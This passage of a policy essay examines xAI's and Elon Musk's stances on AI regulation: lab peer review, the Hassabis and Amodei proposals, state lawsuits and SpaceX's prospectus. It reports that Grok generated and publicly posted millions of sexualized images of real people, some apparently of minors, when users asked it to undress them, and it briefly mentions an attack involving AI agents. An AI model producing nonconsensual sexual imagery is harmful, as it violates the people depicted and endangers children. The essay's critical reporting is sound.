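Collusion is also a risk. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. Calls about security flaws would probably be lawful, but an agreement to hold back a product might not be. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. Musk's plan reduces this problem, because competitors would only report dangers and the developer would still choose its release date. The plan does less to stop labs from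 quietly going easy on each other, since each would know that the others would soon review its own next model. With five or six reviewers, though, only one would need to speak up for a danger to be reported.

The Economist's editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes, asked whether Sam Altman would fear that Musk wanted to steal OpenAI's ideas. Musk replied that a short test through an API doesn't give the model away. A competitor can still collect a model's answers and train its own model on them. Developers could limit the number of questions and log them, but stricter limits would make the tests less thorough. Musk is more relaxed about rivals than xAI's lawyers are in the AB 2013 case, but the two positions are compatible because answers from an API don't directly reveal a model's data sources.

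The objection that the proposal lacks enforcement is harder to answer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that companies racing for customers and investment will behave badly unless regulation changes their incentives. Musk can point out that the government did act on Mythos, so a company that ignored a warning would be taking a risk. But that risk depends on the government's willingness to act again, and a company that skipped the review might never receive a warning.

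Reviews before release would also miss dangers that arise earlier. The day after the interview, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, which began during an internal test, when no competitor would have been testing the models.

Reviewing rivals' models could also take a lot of work. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had all released models within the previous month. If all four kept up that pace and reviewed every release, each would have three rival models to test every month. Adding Meta and two Chinese companies would raise that to six. Limiting reviews to major advances would reduce the work, but someone would have to decide which models qualify.

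### The forum that xAI had not joined

Part of Musk's first step already existed. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about vulnerabilities and threats through an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum. They don't give each other unreleased models, so Musk's second step would be new.

xAI was not a member when Musk spoke, and it does not appear to have announced since then that it has joined. When Minton Beddoes asked why the companies weren't already cooperating in this way, Musk said he had suggested it to Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and would talk to Amodei too. Joining the forum would have been a simple way for xAI to begin.

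### Musk's response to Hassabis

Musk spoke to Hassabis for several hours before Hassabis published his own plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, in mid-July. Hassabis proposes an American standards body overseen by the federal government. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises stockbrokers and is funded by the securities industry.

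Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body would use scores on regularly updated tests to decide which models count as frontier models. Its board would include independent experts, and it could coordinate a slowdown among the labs if necessary.

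This answers several of the objections to Musk's plan. The reviewers would be independent of competitors, a developer would not have to show its model to competitors, and the review would eventually bind everyone. The main disadvantage is that it would take much longer to set up than a phone call.

Musk called the essay "a thoughtful framework overall and certainly a good starting point for discussions". That praise did not commit him to accepting a mandatory test, though Benzinga's *Elon Musk Just Agreed With Google* treats it as an endorsement. A week later he recommended something lighter to The Economist. In September he reportedly helped talk Trump out of a federal testing body, which may have differed from the one Hassabis wanted. Together, these responses suggest that Musk liked the idea of cooperation between labs more than the idea of a regulator.

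### What "Dario is right" endorsed

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. He argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on safety can keep up. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, he wrote, and the Hugging Face attack showed what a more capable group of AI agents might do. He did not ask anyone to stop training models. He proposed three steps:

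| Amodei's step | What it would involve | Closest part of Musk's July proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts work inside each company with employee-like access, and check its training as well as its finished models | None; competitors would test a nearly finished model from outside |
| Coordination among democracies | Companies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Regular calls, but no limits on speed |
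| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones and try to verify compliance | Reviews that include Chinese companies |

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to require it of other developers. The second and third steps depend on other companies and governments.

Musk replied within hours. According to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), his whole response was "Dario is right." This is most naturally read as agreement with the essay's main claim, that the industry should slow down. We can't tell from the post whether he supports embedded evaluators, a law requiring them or a limit on the speed of development, and it doesn't commit xAI to anything. He also didn't use it to endorse the separate legislative proposal on model testing that Anthropic had released with an earlier essay by Amodei.

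Altman's reply was more specific. He wrote that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, according to *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026). *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) says that three chief executives were now calling for a global slowdown, but Musk's post is weak evidence that he was one of them.

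Musk's agreement is consistent with his July remark about the stop button, since Amodei wanted to slow development, not stop it. But his tone has changed, as he had said that all roads seemed to lead to faster AI. The Hugging Face attack may have helped to change his mind.

Grech argues that the three words required no sacrifice from Musk. They did briefly put him at odds with Trump, who called the essay's premise a "sick conspiracy" two days later. But Grech notes that by September 17, neither Musk nor Altman had said anything more in the essay's defense.

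### Government testing and the White House accord

xAI had already accepted government reviewers before Musk questioned their competence. In May 2026 it agreed, along with Google and Microsoft, to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine its models before release. Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported that the center would look for risks to cybersecurity and national security. The two positions can be reconciled if Musk objects to officials deciding on their own what a company may release, and not to officials running tests.

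In his June order, Trump then asked AI companies in general to do something similar voluntarily. OpenAI said it had shown the government what GPT-5.6 Sol could do before launching it. xAI does not appear to have said whether it did the same for Grok 4.5 or Grok 4.6. The Grok 4.5 model card doesn't mention a government test, but one could still have taken place.

On September 29, Musk went to the White House for the signing of an accord on "Super Intelligence", Trump's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the companies that signed promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that xAI was one of them, that the audits would include external ones, and that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

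For now it has none. *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars* (webindia123, 2026) reported that Trump described it as morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Still, it is a firmer commitment than Musk's post, because the company itself made it and it includes a role for outside auditors.

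### Amodei's November plan and xAI's schedule

In late November, Amodei (2026) turned his argument into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Musk does not appear to have responded by early December, but only days had passed, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

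There is also no public sign that xAI has slowed down. It released Grok 4.6 on August 12, as SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reported, about a month after it put Grok 4.5 on the EU market. Both releases came before Musk's September post, so they aren't evidence of whether he acted on it, but xAI does not appear to have announced any delay since.

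That doesn't prove he was insincere. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explains why a company might favor a general slowdown but refuse to go first. Everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down, but a lab that slows down alone falls behind. This is a weaker excuse for refusing embedded evaluators, because a company can let them in without delaying a model. Anthropic has begun working with them and OpenAI has promised to, but Musk has made no such promise for xAI.

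## Do the positions fit xAI's commercial interests and conduct?

xAI's positions mostly fit its commercial interests and conduct. It has fought rules that threatened its products or its control over data, and it has accepted safety rules that cost it little. The main exception is Musk's support for SB 1047, a bill that would have been harder for xAI to comply with than for a company like Google. The costs in this table are estimates based on what each rule requires, because the companies have not published figures.

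| Rule | Position | Cost for xAI | Cost for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Musk endorsed it | Outside audits, shutdown controls and liability for releasing a dangerous model | The same duties; easier for Google to absorb, harder for Meta, which gave its models away |
| EU safety and security chapter | xAI signed | Testing, reports and security work, much of which the AI Act requires anyway | The same |
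| EU transparency and copyright chapters | xAI refused | Record-keeping and perhaps the loss of some web data | The same; most large rivals accepted it |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | None stated | A published safety framework and regular reports | The same; Anthropic already did most of it |
| California's AB 2013 | xAI is suing | One short web posting so far, but more if the state demands detail | The same, even for small developers |
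| Colorado's SB 24-205 (repealed) | xAI sued | Bias checks, documentation and some liability for customers' decisions | Probably more for rivals with more business customers |
| Minnesota's ban on fake nudes | xAI is suing | Stricter filters and perhaps the loss of some image features | Probably less for rivals with stricter products |
| Peer review between labs (voluntary) | Musk proposed it | Staff time and a short wait before release | The same, though delay costs the leading lab most |

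The maximum penalties differ widely. SpaceX's AI business, which includes X, spent $7.7 billion on data centers and other capital projects in the first three months of 2026, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the June 2026 amendment to its prospectus. That is about $86 million a day, so the largest fine for one violation of SB 53, $1 million, equals roughly 17 minutes of that spending. In Minnesota, 1,000 violations could cost $500 million, nearly a sixth of the AI business's 2025 revenue.

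### Four explanations

xAI's positions could reflect a principle: governments should prevent catastrophes but should not control speech or data. In that case we would expect xAI to support SB 53 and the RAISE Act openly and to oppose AB 2013 and the Colorado law.

If commercial interest explains xAI's positions, the company should oppose rules that threaten its products and favor rules that burden its rivals more than itself. If xAI supports only measures that require little of it, it should back voluntary promises and duties it already has. If Musk has changed his mind since 2024, he and xAI should have become less willing to accept binding rules.

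| What Musk or xAI did | Principle | Commercial interest | Low cost | Change of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk backed SB 1047 | Fits | Doesn't fit | Partly fits | Fits |
| xAI signed the EU safety chapter | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| xAI refused the EU copyright chapter | Fits | Fits | Partly fits | Fits |
| xAI stayed silent on SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Doesn't fit | Fits | Fits | Fits |
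| xAI sued over AB 2013 | Fits | Partly fits | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |
| xAI sued over Colorado's law | Fits | Partly fits | Fits | Fits |
| xAI sued over Minnesota's ban | Partly fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Musk reportedly argued against a federal testing body | Doesn't fit | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The EU signature and the White House accord fit every explanation, so they can't help us choose between explanations. SB 1047 and AB 2013 are much more informative, though the EU signature gets the most attention as proof that xAI takes safety seriously.

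Musk's support for SB 1047 counts against a purely commercial explanation, because he took a small risk of binding his own company to rules that larger rivals could meet more easily. xAI's lawsuit over AB 2013 suggests that it also objects to inexpensive rules. The company complied with a short web posting the day after it sued, and a lawsuit that reaches a federal appeals court surely costs more than that. xAI may fear that California will later demand more, but it could have waited to see whether that happened before suing.

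A change of view explains why Musk went from endorsing a binding law to proposing informal calls between labs, but not the lawsuit over AB 2013. X sued California over its social media disclosure law in September 2023, almost a year before Musk backed SB 1047, so his companies opposed forced disclosure before any change in his view. The explanation is also hard to test, because almost anything Musk has opposed since 2024 could count as evidence for it.

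The Colorado case doesn't fit well with the theory that xAI uses regulation to gain an advantage over competitors. SpaceX told investors that it has few AI customers compared with some of its competitors. Colorado's law regulated what business customers did with AI, so it would probably have created more work for OpenAI or Microsoft than for xAI, and an xAI victory would have helped those companies too.

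The principle that governments should guard against catastrophe is hardest to reconcile with how xAI and Musk responded to SB 53 and the federal testing body. Both were obvious chances to support that principle. xAI ignored SB 53, and if press reports are right, Musk used his access to the president to argue against the testing body. He has not publicly asked for a different body with binding powers.

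### Whose data may an AI company use?

SpaceX is one of the few companies that own both a frontier model and a large social network. It told investors that users publish about 350 million posts a day on X, that public posts improve Grok's training, and that Grok's "proprietary access" to them is an advantage over competitors. It also warned that Grok's development could suffer if people left X or posted less.

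X doesn't let competitors use the same material freely. In June 2025 it changed its developer agreement to forbid the use of posts to train or fine-tune a frontier model. Since November 2024 its terms of service have also set damages of $15,000 per million posts for people who collect posts in bulk without permission. At that rate, copying a single day's posts would cost $5.25 million:

350 × $15,000 = $5.25 million

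X's own users get less protection, because xAI can train Grok on their public posts unless they opt out. In August 2024, the month Musk endorsed SB 1047, Ireland's Data Protection Commission took X to court over its use of Europeans' posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop using some of them.

Musk has said he would go much further than loosening copyright. In April 2025 Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, wrote "delete all IP law", and Musk replied, "I agree." There is some reason to take him seriously, at least on patents, because in 2014 Tesla, the carmaker he runs, promised not to sue anyone who used its patents in good faith. But without intellectual property law, xAI's trade secret claim against California would have little legal basis.

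X's own lawsuit over data shows the difficulty. X sued Bright Data, an Israeli company that collects and sells data from public web pages, for copying posts. In May 2024 William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, dismissed X's first complaint. X's users own the copyright in their posts, and Alsup found that X was trying to use contracts and state law to create a similar right for itself. He also pointed out that X relied on legal protections for platforms that merely host other people's material.

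X can reasonably object to mass copying without believing that posts deserve strong copyright, because it pays for the servers that scrapers use. But its ban on training applies even to developers who pay for access, so protecting the servers can't be its only purpose.

xAI is now on the other side of the argument too. In December 2025 the journalist John Carreyrou and other authors sued it along with five other AI companies, alleging that they had trained models on pirated books. SpaceX disclosed that it was defending a copyright suit over training data and expected that there could be more. Music publishers had already sued X in 2023 for leaving up posts that contained their songs. The court dismissed most of their claims, and X planned to ask it to dismiss the rest after a Supreme Court ruling in favor of an internet provider.

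xAI may have been reluctant to sign the EU copyright chapter because it feared such lawsuits. The chapter asks for a single written policy and a contact point for complaints, and both could produce documents that authors' lawyers would want to see. But the authors also sued OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which all signed the chapter, so fear of lawsuits can't be the whole explanation.

xAI's conduct fits commercial interest better than any general view of who should control data. If Musk thought that information should be free, X would let others train on its posts. If he thought that owners should decide, xAI could have signed a chapter that mostly asks developers to respect owners' wishes. Instead, his companies keep their own data closed and avoid promising to leave other people's alone. In practice xAI may behave better than this suggests, since it reports that it respects website owners'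 opt-outs.

### The sexualized images of early 2026

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs that others had posted. Grok published many of the images as public replies. Most of the victims were women, but many pictures showed minors, according to *Grok-Skandal* (2026), a German news report.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, or roughly 190 a minute. About 23,000 appeared to show children. The group examined a random sample of 20,000 images out of 4.6 million and scaled up the results:

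23,000 ÷ 4.6 million = 0.5 percent, or about 100 images in the sample

The sample contained only about 100 such images, so the figure for children could be off by a fifth in either direction by chance. The group also counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualized, so many of the 3 million were probably legal. Even if the true figures were half as large, this was abuse on a very large scale.

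xAI responded in stages. On January 9, 2026, it limited image generation on X to paying customers, which reduced the number of images but also made the feature a reason to subscribe. Five days later it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Musk denied knowing of any naked images of minors made by Grok, as *SpaceX Warns That Grok's NSFW AI Is Risky Business* (2026) recalled. That denial was narrower than it sounded, because an image can sexualize a child without showing the child naked. He also accused the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship.

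| Authority | Law | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK's media regulator | Online Safety Act | Opened a formal investigation of X on January 12, 2026 |
| California's attorney general | State laws on consumer protection and sexual images | Opened an investigation on January 14 and demanded on January 16 that xAI stop |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Opened a formal investigation of X on January 26 |
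| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | EU privacy law | Opened a large inquiry in February |
| Oregon and Virginia | State consumer protection law | Sued in November |

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. On June 1, SpaceX told investors that investigations of the images were continuing in the United States and abroad. The only EU fine in SpaceX's notes on legal proceedings was over X's blue checkmarks, its records of advertisements and its treatment of outside researchers, not the images. The European Commission imposed that €120 million fine on X, xAI and Musk in December 2025, and they have challenged the decision in court.

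Two groups of anonymous plaintiffs also sued xAI in California in January and March, and the city of Baltimore sued in March. In Oregon's case, Attorney General Dan Rayfield accuses the companies of misleading consumers about Grok's safeguards and hiding risks they knew about (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). He also alleges that they treated the lack of safeguards as a selling point. *Musk's SpaceX Slapped With Lawsuits Over Explosion of Sick Images* (Thompson, 2026) reported that more states were investigating.

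xAI blames the users. In a statement quoted by Silverman, it called protecting children "non-negotiable" and wrote that the people responsible had deliberately broken its terms of service and worked hard to get around its safeguards. It also said that it had acted promptly to tighten its protections and kept testing them. In July 2026 it sued some of the users, *Grok-Skandal* reported.

Millions of images in 11 days are hard to explain by users working to defeat the safeguards, though some surely did, especially as many people made theirs by posting a one-line request in public. About two weeks after this began, xAI stopped much of it by changing the product, so it could presumably have made that change before releasing the feature.

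The EU has since banned AI "nudification" apps. The ban began to apply on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It is too early to know how regulators will apply the ban to Grok, a general chatbot rather than an app made for undressing people.

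### Everyday harms and catastrophic ones

The American frontier safety laws would have done little about the Grok images, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover single disasters and the images hurt a great many people separately.

The EU safety chapter covers slightly more, because its incident reports also include serious harm to fundamental rights. xAI may therefore have had to send the AI Office a report, depending on which of its models made the images. The public can't check, because the reports are confidential.

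Authorities relied mainly on existing laws, such as those on consumer protection, privacy and online platforms. Breaking them can also be much more expensive. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, and the European Commission can fine it up to 6 percent under the Digital Services Act. If the regulators counted the whole SpaceX group's 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion, the limits would be about $1.9 billion and $1.1 billion.

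xAI therefore has far more money at stake under rules on everyday harms than under SB 53. It has accepted SB 53 without complaint and is suing Minnesota over its ban on fake nudes. This pattern is what we would expect from a company that weighs rules by their cost. A principled objection to censorship would also explain the Minnesota lawsuit, but less well, because xAI agrees that the state may stop people from distributing such images without consent.

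The episode also lends some support to Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 focused on a model's size and ignored how people used it. A much smaller model than Grok could have undressed people in photographs. The damage came from connecting an image editor to a huge social network and letting strangers edit each other's pictures. This shows why a state needs other laws as well, though it doesn't make SB 1047 a bad answer to biological weapons.

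One principle that might reconcile xAI's positions is that developers should be responsible for preventing catastrophes, while users should answer for ordinary misuse. The reason for the difference would be that nobody can undo a catastrophe and the culprit could never pay for the damage. This principle would explain why Musk backed SB 1047, why xAI objects to sharing liability for its customers' hiring decisions, and why xAI sued the people who made the images.

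The principle makes sense for a tool with many good uses that someone abuses in secret. It is much less convincing for a feature that xAI designed to be permissive, marketed as "spicy" and connected to X. Victims also can't easily sue thousands of anonymous users around the world, and only xAI can change the product for everyone.

### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its public offering, on May 20 and amended it on June 1. It listed its shares on June 12 and raised $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. Companies can be liable for misleading investors in registration documents, so they have a strong reason to disclose problems there that they would leave out of a press release.

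SpaceX was franker about Grok's image features in the prospectus than in its later public statement. It told investors that "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode "present heightened risks", including "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". In November, xAI attributed the same kind of imagery to people who evaded its safeguards. Both accounts can be true, but only the prospectus treats the product's design as part of the problem.

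The warning to investors on page 31 of the prospectus may matter in Oregon, where the state alleges that the companies failed to tell consumers about known risks. Disclosing a risk to investors doesn't inform parents. But the warning dates from May, so it doesn't prove that xAI understood the risk in December.

SpaceX also warned that it could lose access to some markets because of the image investigations. Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) had reported that warning from a draft in April. The June amendment adds that SpaceX had lost such access before.

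SpaceX's amended prospectus warns investors that the EU AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act could raise costs, delay products or force the company to change "less constrained modes". xAI has not challenged these safety laws. The prospectus's passages on AI regulation don't name AB 2013 or Colorado's law, the two state laws that xAI was fighting in court.

The notes on legal proceedings also leave out the California and Colorado lawsuits. This has an innocent explanation, since the notes concern cases in which SpaceX might have to pay, and a company that sues to block a law usually risks little more than its legal fees.

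SpaceX's warnings to investors about trade secrets are harder to reconcile with xAI's case against California. SpaceX said it could lose secrets through hacking, theft or disloyal employees, but it didn't give a disclosure law as an example. The list was not meant to be complete, and xAI's posting under AB 2013 had revealed nothing that xAI considered secret. Still, if SpaceX's lawyers had thought the law was about to destroy valuable property, they would probably have mentioned it.

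The prospectus also describes bias differently than xAI did in Colorado, where xAI portrayed the duty to prevent discrimination as pressure to make Grok repeat the state's opinions. In the prospectus, SpaceX listed "unwanted forms of bias" among the defects that AI models can have, along with errors and made-up facts, and admitted that such defects can be hard to detect. Colorado gave a similar reason for requiring developers to look for them.

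The Colorado complaint depends on the idea that developers express their views through the way they build a model. SpaceX likewise told investors that models reflect the values and design choices of their creators, and it presented Grok's commitment to seeking the truth as a reason to buy the product. xAI's lawyers therefore did not invent the free speech argument for the case. It is also part of the sales pitch, which makes it hard to separate principle from commercial interest.

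Another passage undermines the theory that xAI wants regulation to keep out competitors. SpaceX warned that AI rules could reduce the number of new companies entering the market and that this would hurt its own AI business. Besides selling a chatbot, SpaceX rents computing power to other AI developers, so it can profit from their growth.

The prospectus doesn't estimate the cost of any of the AI cases. SpaceX had set aside $530 million for probable losses in lawsuits at the end of 2025 and $399 million three months later, but the prospectus doesn't break down either sum by case. The total fell over the same months that the first image lawsuits were filed, so we can't treat it as an estimate of what those lawsuits will cost.

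SOC Investment Group, which works with union-backed pension funds, complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that SpaceX had left out information, Bloomberg Government reported. This included a March post in which Musk said that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up" after many of its staff had left. The group was worried about the value of the business, but the departures also matter for regulation because xAI needs people who can carry out its safety promises.

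### Is xAI consistent?

No independent expert appears to have defended xAI's record as a whole, but one could build a good defense from its own filings and Musk's statements. Musk asked for AI regulation years before he had an AI company, and X was already fighting forced disclosure when he backed SB 1047. Since then xAI has signed many safety commitments in Europe and has not sued over any frontier safety law. Someone can consistently believe that governments should stop AI from killing people but should not tell companies what to say or how to correct opinions in a model's output.

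This defense works well for the Colorado lawsuit and for Musk's record up to 2024. It is weaker for safety laws since then, because he and xAI have left those laws alone rather than supported them.

Tyler Whitmer and Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology make the most serious criticism in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (2026). They compare the training data summaries to the ingredient list on a food package, and place xAI in a long line of companies that resisted disclosure rules, including food manufacturers that fought nutrition labels and drug companies that objected to disclosing side effects. They argue that if xAI wins on free speech grounds, its case will become "a roadmap for challenging every state AI transparency law", including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

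The history is less damaging than they suggest, because it shows that companies often oppose disclosure for selfish reasons, not that xAI's legal arguments are wrong. They are also xAI's opponents in court. Their word "every" is too strong, because the safety laws are better justified than AB 2013.

Their main point is still a real problem for the defense, which depends on a clear line between safety laws and disclosure laws. The safety laws that states have passed work mostly through disclosure. Whitmer and Rashkovich also show that information about training data can be a safety matter. Researchers found images of child sexual abuse in a dataset used to train an early image generator, and they found them only because they could inspect the dataset. After the events of January 2026, parents have good reason to ask what Grok's image models were trained on.

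xAI could have fought AB 2013 on trade secrets and vagueness alone, with little danger to the safety laws. Lawyers normally use every argument they have, so the free speech claim doesn't prove that xAI wants to bring down the other laws. But a company that valued those laws would have had a strong reason to leave that claim out, or at least to limit it to the two questions about purpose.
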